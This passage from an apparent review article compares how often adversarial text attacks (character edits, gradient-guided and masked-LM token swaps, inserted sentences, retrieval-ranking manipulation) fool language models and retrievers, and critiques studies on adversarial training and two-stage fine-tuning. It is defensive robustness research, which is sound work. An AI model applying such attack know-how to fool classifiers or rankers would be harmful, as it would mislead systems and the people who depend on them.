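| Parameters | Character and word edits | Token swaps guided by gradients | Swaps guided by a masked language model | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.46% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |
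| 8 billion | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.01% |

The mid-sized model was the hardest to fool with edits, and the largest was no harder to fool this way than the smallest. Inserted sentences fooled larger models more often, but the success rate stayed low. Three models are too few to establish a trend. Size was also not the only difference between them, because the largest started from Llama 3.1 and the other two from Llama 3.2.

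Another of their tests supports the point about attack compute. They used a BERT-based retriever, which ranks passages by how similar their embeddings are to the query's, and edited irrelevant passages to try to make them rank first. With a limited search, adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from 72.2% to 9.3%. When the search could try 16 times as many edited passages, the same training cut it only from 99.7% to 78.0%.

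Robustness also transferred poorly between kinds of attack, just as Howe and colleagues found that it transferred poorly between positions in the text. Training a 0.6-billion-parameter ranking model on inserted text reduced the success rate of inserted sentences from 21.1% to 0.2%, but character and word edits succeeded 96.2% of the time, up from 94.2%. Tamber and colleagues achieved the broadest protection by combining several kinds of training, but edits guided by a masked language model still succeeded on over 90% of texts against models trained this way.

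### Fine-tuning twice

A model's training history can also affect its robustness. Developers with few labelled examples often fine-tune a model on a larger, related dataset first. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects robustness, using three datasets that covered hate speech, political bias and gender bias respectively. They fine-tuned one version of each model on only 600 texts from the target dataset, and another on 12,000 texts from one of the other datasets and then on the same 600. They attacked both versions with TextFooler and A2T.

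The table shows their results averaged over the three datasets and both attacks. The last column shows how often the extra stage raised the success rate, counting each combination of dataset and attack separately.

| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy, one stage | Attack success, one stage | Attack success, two stages | How often success rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 74.4% | 46.5% | 53.0% | 92% |
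| BERT-large | 340 million | 71.9% | 49.2% | 50.8% | 75% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 76.1% | 41.5% | 49.0% | 100% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 78.0% | 40.6% | 44.7% | 67% |
| GPT-2-large | 762 million | 76.2% | 44.2% | 44.8% | 50% |
| GPT-2-xl | 1.5 billion | 78.0% | 49.5% | 52.1% | 75% |
| Gemma | 2 billion | 75.2% | 55.9% | 56.6% | 58% |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 79.4% | 50.0% | 48.8% | 42% |

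The extra stage made the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa easier to fool by six and eight points, and the large versions by two and four. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would have missed this, because BERT's average accuracy hardly changed. Turbal and colleagues suggest that the models may forget useful features or learn misleading shortcuts in the first stage, but did not test either explanation.

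The paper concludes that larger models lose less robustness from the extra stage. That fits BERT and RoBERTa, but GPT-2-xl lost more robustness than the smaller GPT-2-large. The three largest models also used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, so their results combine the effects of size and tuning method. A smaller increase in attack success rate also doesn't mean that a model is more robust. The success rate against Gemma rose by less than a point, but Gemma was the easiest model in the table to fool both before and after the extra stage.

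Turbal and colleagues also trained BERT on each of the three datasets, with and without adversarial texts making up 10% of the training data. With the adversarial texts included, A2T's final success rate fell from 33.1% to 26.4% on gender bias and from 29.7% to 28.2% on political bias, but rose from 21.6% to 25.3% on hate speech.

### Encoders and large language models

A comparison between an encoder and a prompted language model has to start from their clean accuracy. Wang and Lin found that DeBERTa classified 95.2% of ordinary SST-2 sentences correctly, while Llama3-8B reached 90.1% and Phi3-3.8B reached 87.2%, even when prompted to reason step by step. On the MRPC paraphrase task, DeBERTa led Llama3-8B by more than nine points.

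But their table also includes earlier results for ChatGPT-3.5, which reached 98% on SST-2 after seeing five examples in its prompt. (All its scores are even whole numbers, which suggests a test of only about 50 texts.) Low accuracy is therefore a reason to leave out only particular language models on particular tasks. Wang and Lin's other objection applies more widely. The wording of the prompt affects the result, so it is hard to separate the model's robustness from the prompt's.

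Gidatkar and colleagues report that attacks never succeeded against RoBERTa or the text-generating model Flan-T5, and call both remarkably resilient. But Flan-T5's clean accuracy was only 35%, which is worse than guessing. The RoBERTa result comes from seven attacked texts. An attack that succeeded a third of the time would still fail on all seven about 6% of the time, so the test can't rule out a substantial weakness.

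Turbal and colleagues provide a fairer comparison because they fine-tuned all the models on the same texts and attacked them in the same way. After a single stage of fine-tuning, Phi-2 and RoBERTa-large had similar clean accuracy, at 79.4% and 78.0%. The attacks succeeded on 50.0% of texts against Phi-2 and on 40.6% against RoBERTa-large, which has about an eighth as many parameters. Gemma and BERT were also close in clean accuracy, but the attack success rate was nine percentage points higher against Gemma. LoRA may explain some of the difference, and both generative models, Phi-2 and Gemma, are several years old. Sultana and colleagues often fooled the newer GPT-4o with rewriting attacks, but they did not test an encoder for comparison.
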